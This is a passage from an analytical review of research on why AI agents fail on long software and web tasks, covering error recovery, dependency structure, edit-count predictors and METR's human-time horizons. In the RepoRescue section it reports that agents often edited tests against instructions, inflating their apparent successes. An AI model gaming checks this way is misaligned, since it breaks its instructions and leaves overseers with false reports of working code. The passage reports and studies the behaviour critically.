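Tests of newer agents on more realistic tasks show the same general decline, but the longer tasks usually differ from the shorter ones in other ways. In *Openhagen Worlds* (2026), a benchmark of simulated scientific investigations, GPT-6.1 Sol solved most single questions and 8 of 14 investigations with eight stages. This implies 93% success per stage, which would give 40% success over 13 stages and 25% over 20. On three sets of eight investigations with 13 to 20 stages, the model solved at most two per set. That is somewhat worse than p^n predicts, but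 eight attempts per set are too few to rule out chance.

The scaffold affects how quickly performance declines as the number of steps grows. *ExeWorldBench* (2026) tests models on writing code for 3D scenes in which one event sets off the next. On one type of task, GPT-6 Astra's score on 13-step sequences was about a fifth of its score on short ones. Its score fell much less when it ran in Codex CLI, OpenAI's coding scaffold.

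*Beyond pass@1* (2026) argues from 23,392 attempts by ten models that reliability falls faster than p^n predicts. Its example is Qwen3 30B, which succeeded on 76% of short tasks but only 22% of tasks about four times as long, where the formula predicts 33%. But average success across all ten models fell only from 76% to 51%, where the formula predicts about 34%. Average success would fall more slowly than predicted if some long tasks were easy.

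Some failures on long tasks happen only because the evaluator stops the run. On the web tasks in *Odysseys* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6 fully completed 44.5% of tasks with a limit of 100 steps and 76.5% with a limit of 200. A predictor trained on the 100-step results would predict failure on tasks that need more than 100 steps, even though the agent could complete many of them with a higher limit.

### Recovering from errors

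Agents often notice and correct their mistakes, but the p^n formula treats every error as final. *When to Intervene?* (Duan, Jia and colleagues, 2026) reports 1,403 errors in 1,259 runs of agents using websites and desktop software. The agents recovered without help from 54.8% of errors in a set of mostly desktop tasks and 32.8% in a set of web tasks. Half of the recoveries in the first set took two steps or fewer. Newer models did better, with Claude Sonnet 4.5 recovering from 65.9% of its errors and Claude 3.7 Sonnet from 45.6%.

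Agents can complete much longer tasks if they correct their errors. Suppose an agent makes an error on 1% of steps but corrects 54.8% of those errors. Lasting errors then occur on 0.45% of steps, and the agent's chance of success falls to 50% after 153 steps, compared with 69 steps if it corrected none.

This adjusted formula still assumes that errors are independent, but the chance of recovery seems to depend on what happened earlier. After recovering from one error, agents recovered from 76.0% of later errors of the same type but only 47.5% of later errors of other types. They may have learned from the first recovery, or some types of error may be easier to fix.

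Agents sometimes complete a task despite an error they never correct. They completed 20.6% of tasks when they recovered from none of their errors, 18.0% when they recovered from some, and 60.0% when they recovered from all. These figures probably overstate the benefit of recovery, because errors on easy tasks tend to be easier to correct.

Errors can also persist or lead to more errors, which makes long tasks harder than p^n predicts. Serval set the ledger's counter 10 too high, and the model kept counting from the wrong number in all 20 runs. When each later message included the correct count, the model returned to it within two steps.

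Wang and colleagues describe an agent that had to ask a coworker, Alex Turner, where to find some code. It renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to someone else, and spent the remaining 81 turns waiting for a reply. They had Claude examine 95 failed runs. The original error typically came 18% of the way through, and 72% of the runs contained evidence of the mistake before they failed. In 88% of those cases, no agent acted on it. The sample has no successful runs, so it can't show how often agents catch such mistakes.

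METR's older data suggest that agents have become less likely to keep repeating actions that don't work. Kwa and colleagues found that GPT-4 did this in 12 of 31 failed runs, compared with 2 of 32 for the later model o1. But o1 gave up too early in 16 runs, twice as many as GPT-4.

Scaffolds can help agents recover from mistakes. *Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection* (2026) describes one that returns the environment to an earlier state after a mistake but lets the agent keep what it learned, which raised average success by up to 6.57 percentage points.

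Correcting errors at every step can let a model complete very long chains of steps. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) solved the Tower of Hanoi with 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves. It gave each move to a model as a separate task and repeated the request until one answer led the others by a set number of votes. If each answer is right 99% of the time and the votes are independent, a lead of three gives about a 34% chance of completing the puzzle without an error, and a lead of four gives 99%.

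This method works only if the votes are independent. If a model consistently gets a particular move wrong, more votes will confirm the error. *LEAD* (2026) calls the inability to recover from such a step a "no-recovery bottleneck", because a model given only the current position has no history that would reveal the mistake. The method also needs a task that someone can divide into small steps in advance, with a short description of everything the next step requires. The Tower of Hanoi meets this condition, but most software projects don't.

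## How dependencies between parts of a task affect failure

A software project is hard to divide into separate steps because its parts constrain each other. If a programmer changes what a function returns, every piece of code that calls the function may have to change. An agent can make most of these changes correctly and still leave the program broken by missing one.

A graph can represent such dependencies, with a point for each part of the task and an arrow from part A to part B if B depends on A's result or has to stay consistent with A. If A and B constrain each other, arrows run in both directions. When the arrows form no loops, decomposition depth is the number of parts on the longest path along them. Two tasks with the same number of parts and arrows can have very different depths.

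The table compares three tasks, each with ten parts. If everything a part depends on is right, an agent gets that part right 90% of the time. Otherwise, it always gets the part wrong.

| Arrangement | Arrows | Depth | Chance that all ten are right | Average number right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No dependencies | 0 | 1 | 35% | 9.0 |
| One part feeds the other nine | 9 | 2 | 35% | 8.2 |
| Each part feeds the next | 9 | 10 | 35% | 5.9 |

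Suppose a task has ten parts, and an agent has a 90% chance of getting each part right when the parts it depends on are right. The chance of complete success is 0.9^10, or 35%, however the parts depend on each other, but the dependencies determine how many parts a mistake ruins. A mistake in the first part ruins all ten if each part depends on the one before it, but only the first if there are no dependencies.

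Dependencies also affect whether an agent can check its work piece by piece. Suppose the agent can test each of the ten parts alone and retry a failed part once. Each part then ends up right 99% of the time, and all ten are right 90% of the time (0.99^10). If the agent can test only the finished whole, it has to redo everything after a failure, and one retry raises its chance of success to 58%. It also makes more attempts at parts, an average of 16.5 compared with 11. If it can test the parts in two groups of five and retry each group once, its chance of success is 69%. These figures assume that the tests are always right and that a second attempt is as likely to succeed as the first.

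### The same tasks with and without earlier mistakes

*SWE-Milestone* (Deng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) measured how much agents' own mistakes hurt their later work. It divided the development history of seven open-source projects into 98 "milestones", each a group of related code changes, with 109 dependencies between them. A milestone became available once the agent had submitted all of its prerequisites.

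Agents either started each milestone from the project's real code, with all earlier work done correctly (the isolated version), or built on their own earlier code (the continuous version). The score for a milestone combined the share of required tests the agent fixed with a penalty for breaking tests that used to pass.

Frontier models scored over 80% on isolated milestones, but the best score in the continuous version was 38%, from Claude Opus 4.6. On the machine-learning library scikit-learn, Claude Sonnet 4.6's score fell from 93% to 21%. No agent fully completed more than about 13% of milestones in the continuous version. Both versions used the same milestones, with reference solutions of the same size, so the difference must come from the state of the code and the long run of work that produced it.

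Scores were lower for later milestones and for those deeper in the graph. The later milestones don't seem to be harder in themselves, because agents working on isolated milestones scored at a fairly steady rate. In the continuous version, agents also added new features at a fairly steady rate, but they broke more and more of what already worked.

Deng and colleagues traced each broken test through the later milestones and found that some failures came from changes to unrelated parts of the project. A graph of intended dependencies can't predict these failures, because the dependencies behind them exist only in the code the agent happened to write.

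The graph also depends partly on how people choose to build it. Deng and colleagues built theirs automatically, by checking which code changes altered lines from earlier changes. For one scikit-learn release, they compared the result with a graph drawn by people, who had grouped changes by purpose. The automated process sometimes split a single purpose into several stages. Both methods started from the finished history of changes, which doesn't exist for a new task.

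### Predicting failure from the size and spread of a fix

Evaluators rarely have a dependency graph, so most predictors use features that are easier to count. Al-Haque and Johnson tested 54 such features on 45,769 bug-fixing tasks. These describe the reference code change, the repository and the issue text. A single agent, Qwen3-Coder-480B with the OpenHands scaffold, had attempted all the tasks.

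They trained models on 80% of the tasks and tested them on the rest. The AUC figures below measure how well the models predicted whether the agent would solve a task at least once. There was only one agent, so differences between strong and weak agents can't inflate these figures.

| Features | Number | AUC | Pass-rate variance explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 54 | 0.863 | 41% |
| Code change and repository | 27 | 0.861 | 40% |
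| Code change alone | 13 | 0.846 | 38% |
| Repository alone | 14 | 0.839 | 35% |
| Repository and issue text | 41 | 0.839 | 36% |
| Issue text alone | 27 | 0.599 | 2.5% |

The three most important features are the number of lines deleted in the code change, the number of hunks (blocks of consecutive changed lines), and the average number of unchanged lines between one hunk and the next. A fix that changes ten lines in a row has one hunk, while a fix that changes ten lines in ten separate places has ten. Higher values of each feature made the model predict failure more often.

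Needing many separate edits is a plausible sign that the parts of a task depend on each other. A bug often needs changes in ten places because those places have to agree. But the agent also has to find all ten, which would be hard even if they were unrelated.

The features also interact. A linear model with the same features had an AUC of 0.750 and explained 17% of the variance. The better models use large sets of decision trees, which can give a feature more weight when another feature is high. The task with the lowest predicted chance of success, 1.3%, came from the website generator Nikola. The task's reference solution was moderately sized, but the repository had many top-level folders.

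The issue text contributed little to the predictions overall, but it mattered more for tasks of medium difficulty. At least one text feature was among the five largest influences on the prediction for 70% of those tasks, compared with 7% of the hardest tasks. The text feature that most often ranked this high was the number of pronouns per sentence. Pronouns can make a description ambiguous.

### What the results mean for a new task

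The most predictive features require the reference solution, which a new bug doesn't have yet. Features from the repository and issue text alone gave an AUC of 0.839. That would still be very good for a prediction made in advance, but the score may depend on how Al-Haque and Johnson divided their data.

They split the data into training and test sets by task rather than by repository. The tasks came from 1,553 repositories, about 29 per repository, so most test tasks probably came from repositories that also appeared in training. Few repositories have exactly the same number of files, folders and bytes, so the repository features may partly identify the repository. A model could then learn that tasks from a particular project usually fail without learning why.

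The results are consistent with this inference. The repository features describe the code around a bug and almost nothing about the bug itself, yet on their own they predict nearly as well as features of the fix. Another explanation is that some repositories really are harder to work in. Testing on repositories absent from training would help distinguish the two explanations. A similar problem arises when a company estimates costs with a model built from other companies' projects.

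About four-fifths of the tasks come from SWE-smith, a collection of artificially created bugs, and the rest come from real code changes. If agents do better on tasks from one source than the other, some features may help predict failure mainly by revealing which source a task came from.

The link between edits and failure seems to hold in other data too. *OmniCode* (Sonwane, Tu et al., 2026) scored each reference solution by adding the number of files, the number of separate edits and one-tenth of the number of changed lines. The Python bugs that the SWE-agent scaffold solved with Claude Sonnet 4.6 had an average score of 5.3, while those it failed to solve averaged 11.0. The gap was larger for Java and C++, but some of those failures reflect the budget, because the agent often reached its spending limit of $2 per task before producing a fix.

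### Edits that differ and edits that are far apart

Counting edits treats them all alike. Renaming a function in 20 places takes 20 identical edits, and a text search can find where to make them. A fix with three edits might add a database field, a check and an error message, each of which has to fit the other two.

Nashid, Hassan and colleagues (2025), in *Characterizing Multi-Hunk Patches*, proposed a measure called hunk divergence, which separates such cases:

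divergence = ln(number of edits) × average difference between pairs of edits

The difference between two edits is scored from 0 to 1, based on how different their wording is and how far apart they are in the code. Identical edits have a divergence of 0, however many there are. Five edits that differ as much as possible have a divergence of ln(5), or about 1.61.

Divergence is closer to a measure of how many different things the agent has to work out than of how much the parts of a task depend on each other. Twenty identical renamings score 0, even though they depend on each other completely, since missing one breaks the program. Five unrelated corrections to different files could score close to the maximum.

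*Beyond Accuracy* (Nashid, Ding et al., 2025) tested four agents on 404 bugs that each needed at least two separate edits. Claude Code used Claude Sonnet 4.5, Codex used GPT-5, and the other two used smaller models. The agents could run the tests that exposed each bug, so they could check the whole fix. The table shows how often they succeeded, grouped by where the reference solution made its edits. A package is a folder of related files.

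| Location of the edits | Bugs | Claude Code | Codex | Gemini CLI | Qwen Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One method | 65 | 100% | 92% | 49% | 25% |
| One file | 201 | 93% | 85% | 50% | 32% |
| Several files in one package | 72 | 88% | 90% | 26% | 19% |
| Several packages | 51 | 92% | 92% | 35% | 24% |
| Widely separated packages | 15 | 87% | 73% | 33% | 13% |

Nashid and colleagues conclude that how widely the edits are spread strongly influences success. The table supports this for Gemini CLI, which did much worse when a fix involved more than one file. The effect is weak for the two stronger agents. Codex did better on bugs that spanned several packages than on bugs within one file, and its drop in the last row reflects only four failures in 15 bugs. The location of the edits seems to have become a less useful predictor as agents improved.

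Divergence was a slightly better predictor of failure. The bugs Claude Code fixed had an average divergence of 0.44, compared with 0.62 for the 29 it didn't fix. The medians were closer, at 0.40 and 0.47, so a few failures with very high divergence account for much of the gap between the averages.

Seven of the 12 bugs that no agent fixed needed edits in only one file. That is close to what one would expect if being confined to one file made little difference, because two-thirds of all the bugs were, though Nashid and colleagues call the result surprising. One of the seven, from the astronomy library Astropy, needed just two similar edits, and all four agents changed the right file without fixing the bug.

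Eight of the 12 came from JacksonDatabind, a Java library that supplied less than 15% of the bugs. Much of its behaviour depends on labels attached to the code and on types that inherit rules from other types. A programmer may have to understand several distant files before making a small change in one of them, but an edit count includes only the change.

### Small fixes with hidden dependencies

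In *Beyond Resolution Rates*, Mehtiyev and Assunção (2026) looked for tasks that were hard despite having small fixes. They collected the results of 19 agents on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. The strongest agent, which used Claude Opus 4.5, solved 79% of them. All 19 agents failed on 55 of the tasks, and 12 of these had reference solutions that changed at most ten lines in a single file. Human annotators had judged that all 12 would take under an hour, and four under 15 minutes.

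Mehtiyev and Assunção compared the 12 tasks with 25 that had similarly small fixes and that every agent solved. Of 90 features, five clearly distinguished the two groups, and none of those five described the code change. One was the number of tests that the fix had to make pass, which averaged 2.4 for the unsolved tasks and 1.2 for the solved ones. Four or five features out of 90 would pass the usual threshold by chance, but the difference in the number of tests was large enough to make chance a less likely explanation.

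One of the unsolved tasks, `matplotlib-23476`, has a fix that is only three lines long but involves a dependency. Matplotlib, a Python library for drawing charts, doubles a figure's dots per inch on high-resolution screens, such as an M1 Mac's, so that the figure displays properly. It stores the original value in a separate variable.

The bug appears when someone saves a figure and loads it again. The saving code stores the figure's dots per inch after the display code has doubled it, and after loading, the display code doubles it again. A figure that should have 200 dots per inch has 400 after one round, then 800. Each piece of code looks reasonable alone, but the saving code stores the doubled number and the display code is written for the original. The two form a loop in the dependency graph, because the display code changes a number that the saving code stores and loading returns to the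 display code.

The best agent spent 61 steps. It found the right file and understood that the number was doubling, then tried to prevent this by changing four files that handle display. The reference solution doesn't change the display code and restores the original number just before saving. The agent made more edits than necessary because it tried to break the loop in the wrong place.

Mehtiyev and Assunção found a similar pattern in most of the 12 tasks. The best agent located the right file in all 12 and edited it in ten. They attribute ten of the failures to poor judgement about where in the program a change belonged. In the other two, the agent abandoned a correct fix or didn't know the right formatting commands.

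This explanation is easy to reach with hindsight, because someone who has seen the reference solution can describe almost any failed fix as a change in the wrong place. Faulty tests are another possible cause. OpenAI's engineers found serious faults in most of the hard tasks they examined from the same benchmark, and one would expect such faults in tasks that need only a tiny fix but that every agent fails. The account of `matplotlib-23476` is still convincing, because readers can follow the doubling step by step.

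### Long runs as a sign of difficulty

All 19 agents in Mehtiyev and Assunção's data took between 14% and 112% more steps when they failed than when they succeeded. But every agent also took more steps on harder tasks, so this comparison can't separate the effect of a long run from the effect of a hard task. A long run alone therefore doesn't show that an agent is struggling with dependencies between parts of the task.

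Mehtiyev and Assunção therefore compared different agents on the same task, using the 416 tasks that some agents solved and others didn't. The pattern reversed, with successful agents taking an average of 44.0 steps and unsuccessful ones 39.6. The successful runs were longer on 63% of the tasks. This means a long run is a poor warning of failure unless the evaluator already knows how hard the task is. It doesn't prove that extra steps help, because stronger agents may tend to work for longer.

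How agents used their steps was more informative. Agents that read more of the code before their first edit solved more tasks (a correlation of 0.68 across the 19 agents), as did agents that spent a larger share of their steps on testing (0.50). Reading may help an agent find dependencies before it breaks them, and testing may let it repair mistakes one at a time. But the strongest models also tended to do more of both, so the correlations may partly reflect model strength.

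### Parts that must change together

In *RepoRescue*, Lin, Zhou and colleagues (2026) studied tasks in which dependencies were hard to avoid. They collected 193 Python projects that had once passed their own tests but failed after updates to Python or to libraries they used. Agents had to make each project work again without a description of the problem.

Lin and colleagues sorted the repairs by how much coordination they required. The table covers 116 projects that they were able to label.

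| Repair needed | Projects | GPT-5.2 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GLM-5 | Kimi K2.5 | MiniMax M2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct replacement | 4 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Changes within one file | 60 | 85% | 78% | 90% | 78% | 72% |
| Changes that spread across files | 38 | 74% | 66% | 92% | 79% | 61% |
| Components that must change together | 14 | 100% | 14% | 14% | 14% | 0% |

Some agents did about as well on repairs that spanned several files as on repairs within one file, and GLM-5 and Kimi K2.5 did slightly better. Four of the five models did much worse when several components had to change together. These four ran in Claude Code, and each repaired at most two of the 14 projects of this kind. GPT-5.2, which ran in Codex, repaired all 14.

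The web-interface library flexx is one of the 14. Its repair had three parts: the loop that schedules events, the connection to the browser, and the bridge that passes messages between Python and JavaScript. The agents in Claude Code often found correct changes for individual parts, but the changes didn't work together. One agent's repair broke the bridge, while another kept the bridge working but left the event loop unrepaired. Testing the whole program would reveal a fault in both cases, but the agent would still have to work out which of its changes to keep.

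Agents sometimes lost progress in this way during a run. Lin and colleagues found that in 30% of failed sessions, the agent either had a clean test run at some point or ended with at least 20% fewer passing tests than at its best.

The difference between GPT-5.2 and the other models is probably smaller than it appears in the last row. Lin and colleagues assigned the labels from successful repairs, so a project that no agent repaired has no label. The other four models had at most six successes combined on the 14 projects, so at least eight probably have a label only because GPT-5.2 succeeded. Its 100% success rate is therefore partly a result of how the projects were chosen. Many of the 67 projects that no agent repaired also needed coordinated changes across the whole codebase.

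Some of the other successes are doubtful too. The agents in Claude Code often edited the tests, even though the instructions forbade it. When Lin and colleagues removed those edits, between 38% and 53% of these agents' successes across all 193 projects disappeared, compared with 4% for GPT-5.2. Correcting for this would lower the figures in the first three rows for the four models in Claude Code, so their drop in the last row would be less steep.

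The labels can't be used to predict failure in advance, because assigning them requires a working repair. But they do show why counting files can mislead. The last two rows both involve changes to several files, yet most agents succeeded much more often on one than on the other.

### How far edit counts stand in for dependency

If the pattern of dependencies matters, a predictor given which parts depend on which should do better than one given only the number of dependencies. Zhao (2026) tested this in *GRADE* on six sets of agent runs. The dependency graphs came from records of finished runs, with an arrow between two steps if, for example, the later step used a file that the earlier one had changed.

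A simple model first predicted failure from the size of the run, such as the number of steps. Adding four summaries of the dependency graph, including its depth and the number of dependencies per step, improved the predictions on three of the six sets. On SWE-Gym, a set of programming runs, AUC rose from 0.663 to 0.804. Zhao then replaced each graph with a false one in which every step depended on the same number of earlier steps, but different ones. The AUC on SWE-Gym was 0.811 with the false graphs. Across the six sets, the average difference in AUC between the real and false graphs was almost exactly zero.

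So the counts did as well as the real pattern, at least with these four summaries. The test could have missed a real effect, because two of them depend only on how many earlier steps each step uses, which the false graphs left unchanged. An arrow also shows only that two steps touched the same thing, not that the later step would have failed without the earlier one.

Edit counts are therefore a reasonable proxy for dependency when ranking tasks in a benchmark that has reference solutions. Fixes with more edits usually involve more places that have to be consistent with each other, and agents fail on them more often. But a routine renaming in 20 places will rank as harder than `matplotlib-23476`, a three-line change that 19 agents failed to make.

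Edit counts predict how often an agent will fail much less reliably, because the same edits can be easy or hard depending on what the agent has to build on. The reference solutions for Deng and colleagues' milestones were identical in the isolated and continuous versions, so a predictor using only edit counts would have given the same forecast for both.

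## Human completion time and what it leaves unexplained

A person doing a task has to work through its steps, learn whatever is new and keep its parts consistent, so the time they take partly reflects the task's depth, novelty and dependencies. METR uses this time to predict whether an agent will fail, which is roughly the reverse of COCOMO, which used a project's features to predict human effort.

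### From human time to a success rate

Kwa and colleagues timed skilled people doing most of the tasks in their study. For the longer tasks, they hired professionals who averaged about five years' experience, and paid bonuses for success and speed. They define a task's length as the geometric mean of the successful times, which gives very slow attempts less weight than an ordinary average would. If three people take 30, 60 and 120 minutes, the geometric mean is 60 minutes and the ordinary average is 70.

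METR then fits a curve to each agent's results:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(log₂ h − log₂ t)))

Here t is the human completion time, h is the agent's 50% time horizon, and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. This is the equation from item response theory with an added slope, the logarithm of human time in place of the task's difficulty, and the logarithm of the horizon in place of the agent's ability. An evaluator can therefore assign a difficulty to a new task without running any agent on it, although someone has to do the task or estimate how long it would take a person.

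The average β on these tasks was about 0.6, according to METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025). Each doubling of a task's length then divides the odds of success by about 1.8. For an agent with a one-hour horizon, the curve gives these predictions:

| Human completion time | Predicted success |
|---|---|
| 12 minutes | 80% |
| 30 minutes | 65% |
| 1 hour | 50% |
| 2 hours | 35% |
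| 4 hours | 23% |
| 8 hours | 14% |

Success falls more slowly here than in the half-life model, which gives the same agent 6% on four-hour tasks.

In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR treats 1,000 separate one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times, rather than as one 1,000-hour task. A typical long task is more like debugging a complex system, where each repair reveals another problem.

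David Rein, a METR researcher, explained the use of human completion time in AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons*, a podcast interview recorded in September 2025. Models could already answer science and maths questions that few people can, yet they failed at errands that almost anyone can do. A scale based on how few people can do a task would miss this. Rein wanted a measure that set expertise aside and came closer to counting the actions a task requires.

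His interviewer, Daniel Filan, pointed out that METR's measure leaves out much of the knowledge a task requires, because it averages only the times of people who succeed. For example, people who know how to solve a simple differential equation may do it about as fast as other people multiply two two-digit numbers by hand. Human time is therefore probably a better stand-in for decomposition depth than for novelty.

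### How closely success follows time

On METR's original 170 tasks, human time explained about 80% of the variation in average success (an R² of 0.83 in Kwa and colleagues' chart and about 0.80 in their text). But 66 of those tasks take a person under a minute, and recent models solve nearly all of them. A critique called *How to game the METR plot* argued that these short tasks accounted for the good fit. When a commenter repeated the calculation without them, R² fell to 0.51, and the rank correlation between human time and average success weakened from −0.90 to −0.71.

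One of the original paper's authors replied that a narrower range of times always lowers R². If every task took 47 minutes, time would explain none of the variation, however well it worked in general. This is a fair defence of the method, but an evaluator choosing among tasks that take minutes or hours is working in the narrower range, where time leaves about half of the variation unexplained. Even so, the correlation of −0.71 is far stronger than the 0.19 that Krsteski and Meyer got from token entropy, although their benchmarks probably covered a smaller range of difficulty.

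A forecast can also be right on average but badly wrong for most individual tasks, as a 50% forecast was for GPT-5 on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours. That range includes GPT-5's horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes. METR reports that the agent always succeeded on about a third of these tasks, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If its pass rate had been 50% on every task, it would have succeeded in all of six runs on fewer than 2% of them.

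In *BRIDGE*, Liu, Gala and colleagues (2026) estimated the difficulty of each task by fitting an item response model to agents' results on METR's tasks and four other benchmarks. They then compared the difficulties of METR's tasks with the human times. The logarithm of human time rose linearly with estimated difficulty, with an R² of 0.81. Each extra unit of difficulty multiplied human time by 2.26, so a task one unit harder than a one-hour task would take a person about 2 hours 16 minutes. This does not independently confirm METR's result, because it uses METR's own tasks, including the very short ones.

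Other benchmarks provide a better test of the line. On Cybench, a set of cybersecurity contest problems, Liu and colleagues used it to predict how long the first human solver took. R² was only 0.45, though 92% of the predictions were within a factor of two. They left out problems that no model solved, because their difficulty is hard to estimate. On SWE-bench Verified, where annotators had sorted tasks into four time ranges, the predicted times rose from each range to the next.

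*BRIDGE* needs rollouts on a task to estimate its human completion time, so it can't predict failure in advance. Asking a language model for the time would avoid the rollouts. Liu and colleagues gave task descriptions to Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2 and asked how long an expert would need. On SWE-bench Verified, the estimates bunched together and did little to separate the longer tasks. On Cybench, the models put the problems in roughly the right order but overestimated the times.

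### Whose time counts

COCOMO II triples its estimate for a team new to the application, the platform and the tools. Kwa and colleagues found larger differences on real issues from one of METR's code repositories, where contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the maintainers.

The agents' results fitted the contractors' times better than the maintainers'. One issue asked for simple comments in ten Python files. It took a maintainer five minutes and a contractor 93, and no agent completed it in about 30 attempts. An evaluator who used the maintainer's time would have expected the agents to succeed. A handful of issues is weak evidence about the size of the gap, but it suggests that evaluators should time people who are new to the code.

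Even among contractors, times vary a great deal. METR (2026), in an analysis of its modelling assumptions, estimates that 80% of individual attempts fall within a factor of about three of a task's true length. For tasks with no successful attempt, METR relies on a researcher's estimate, and 80% of those estimates fall within a factor of four. Errors this large can change predictions substantially. For example, if an agent has a one-hour horizon and METR records a three-hour task as taking one hour, a curve with a β of 0.6 predicts 50% success instead of the 28% it would predict from the true length.

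Human completion times are least reliable for the longest tasks. A statistician who works with METR has said that only about 5 of the 30 longest have times from people who did them. METR also discards failed attempts, and people failed about half of their attempts at the longer tasks. Some gave up because they were bored or lacked a particular skill, and we can learn little about the task from those failures. Others probably failed because the task was hard, and discarding their attempts makes hard tasks look shorter than they are.

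The reanalysis *(Updated) METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories* shows how much horizon estimates depend on this noise. Its model allowed tasks of the same length to differ in difficulty, and it found that some were as hard as typical tasks more than 20 times as long. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, it estimated an 80% horizon of about 21 minutes for tasks of average difficulty for their length, but under one minute for a task picked at random. METR's estimate was 15 minutes. The statistician had built a similar model and got 80% horizons about twice as long as METR's for recent models. He suspected that the reanalysis had counted errors in the estimated times as real differences in difficulty. Tasks of equal length clearly differ in difficulty, but how much will remain uncertain until more people have been timed on them.

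### When agents outgrow the tasks

Since May 2026, METR has warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. The enlarged set has about 230 tasks, but none takes a person more than 30 hours, so it contains little evidence of where a very strong agent begins to fail.

The choice of analysis then has a large effect. METR tried several changes on Claude Opus 4.6, whose published horizon was about 12 hours:

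| Change | 50% horizon |
|---|---|
| None | 12 hours |
| Count every task under 15 minutes as a success | 9 hours |
| Correct roughly for noise in human times | 7 hours 38 minutes |
| Leave out tasks that are publicly available | 7 hours 11 minutes |

The first change shortens the agent's horizon even though it improves the agent's record. Under the curve, success on very easy tasks is almost certain, so a few failures there flatten the fit and move its 50% point to longer tasks. Without those failures, the 50% point moves back to shorter tasks. The last change reflects a few machine-learning tasks on which the model did very well. Anthropic said that it hadn't trained on the public tasks, and METR thought the high scores looked legitimate.

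The choice of tasks creates even more uncertainty. Claude Opus 4.5's horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes has a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes (METR, 2026). With a β of 0.6, the lower end implies 29% success on a five-hour task and the upper end implies 77%. A range this wide is of very little help in deciding whether to pay for the run.

Small samples made horizon estimates unreliable even for weaker agents. *How to game the METR plot* points out that the original set had only 14 tasks between one and four hours long. Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded on about 60% of the tasks of one to two hours, but its fitted horizon was 59 minutes because it failed all six tasks of two to four hours, most of which were cybersecurity contests. Fitting the curve meant treating these failures as an effect of length, although the subject may have been the cause.

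METR also compared different curves by leaving out one family of similar tasks at a time and predicting the results on it. The most accurate curves gave every agent the same slope, because estimating a separate slope for each agent added more noise than information. With a shared slope, agents differ only in their horizons, just as they differ only in ability in the simplest item response model.

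### Where time stops working

METR's 2025 comparison used published scores from nine benchmarks. Horizons on science questions, maths contests and programming were mostly between 50 and 200 minutes, similar to those on METR's own tasks. On tasks that require operating a computer through its screen, they were 40 to 100 times shorter. An agent might have a one-hour horizon for programming and a horizon 50 times shorter for desktop work. If β is 0.6 for both, its predicted success on a one-hour task is 50% for programming and about 3% for desktop work. Human completion time is therefore of little use for predicting success without a horizon measured on the same kind of task.

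On some benchmarks, task length barely predicted success. METR set a minimum slope of 0.25, at which doubling a task's length multiplies the odds of failure by 1.28. If more than half of the models had a lower slope on a benchmark, METR considered a time horizon meaningless for that benchmark.

Video-MME, which asks questions about videos, was one such case. Gemini 1.5 Pro answered 81.7% of questions correctly for videos under two minutes and 67.4% for videos of 30 to 60 minutes. If that trend continued, its accuracy would fall below 50% only for videos more than 1,000 minutes long. METR then ran GPT-4o-mini on another benchmark that records how much of each video is relevant to the question. Accuracy fell by 0.9 percentage points with each doubling of the relevant part, a change too small to distinguish from zero.

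These tests measured video length, which may differ a lot from the time a person needs, since people can skip ahead. METR suggests that a longer video doesn't add steps to the answer. A person may have to find two moments in the video whether it lasts five minutes or an hour. This fits the evidence on decomposition depth. Length should predict failure when extra time means more steps that must succeed, and less so when it means more material to search.

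On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, human completion time seemed to predict GPT-4 Turbo's success well but was a poor predictor for the much stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro. The questions vary little in length, and once a model gets most of them right, its few errors may come from faulty questions or gaps in its knowledge. Time was a strong predictor on LiveCodeBench, a set of competitive programming problems, but METR suspects that the longer problems there are also harder in other ways.

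### Freelance prices

METR found no significant correlation between the price range of a job in OpenAI's benchmark SWE-Lancer and the success of OpenAI's model o1. The benchmark has about 1,400 software jobs from the freelance site Upwork, for which clients paid over $1 million in total. If human time predicts success, price should too, because clients usually pay more for work that takes longer.

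METR was surprised because the jobs seem similar to those in other programming benchmarks. Months later, the co-author writing for METR still had no explanation. Prices may partly reflect urgency, the client's budget or the freelancer's country, so a $1,000 job doesn't necessarily take ten times as long as a $100 one. The price might also cover work that the tests don't check, such as discussing requirements with the client. Timing people on a sample of the jobs would show whether price is a poor measure of time here or time is a poor predictor of o1's success.

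### Whether time is enough

Suppose two tasks each take a skilled person two hours. One has clear instructions and tests the agent can run. The other has vague instructions, and a single careless command can destroy the data. If human time captured everything that makes a task hard, agents would fail both equally often. Time would then be a sufficient predictor, meaning that no other feature would improve the forecast once the time is known.

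Kwa and colleagues have some evidence against this. For each model and task, they calculated how far the model's success was above or below the level predicted from human completion time. These residuals were correlated between models (0.38 on average), so models tended to do unexpectedly badly on the same tasks. Something other than recorded time makes those tasks hard, but it might not be a property of the work itself. If METR recorded a three-hour task as taking one hour, every model would do worse than predicted. A faulty test would have the same effect.

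A more direct test used 16 "messiness" factors, which Kwa and colleagues chose as ways real work might be harder than their tasks. Two contractors and a researcher marked each factor as present or absent, and a task's messiness score is the number of factors present. The table groups the factors by subject.

| Subject | Factors |
|---|---|
| Mistakes and resources | A limited resource the agent can use up; a state that is hard to reset; a real risk of irreversible mistakes; opponents that exploit weak play |
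| Surroundings | Conditions that change on their own; effects that are hard to trace to a cause; real-time coordination |
| Goals and scoring | Scoring that isn't fully automatic; unstated requirements; unclear scoring rules; no ready-made way to check an answer |
| Kind of work | A real problem that nobody has simplified; a need to gather information; an unusual constraint that makes the task harder; changing the agent's own tools or code; improving the agent's general abilities |

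The "unusual constraint" factor is METR's version of novelty. No factor directly measures depth, and real-time coordination is the factor closest to dependency structure. Several other factors affect how easily an agent can recover from an error, which matters on long tasks.

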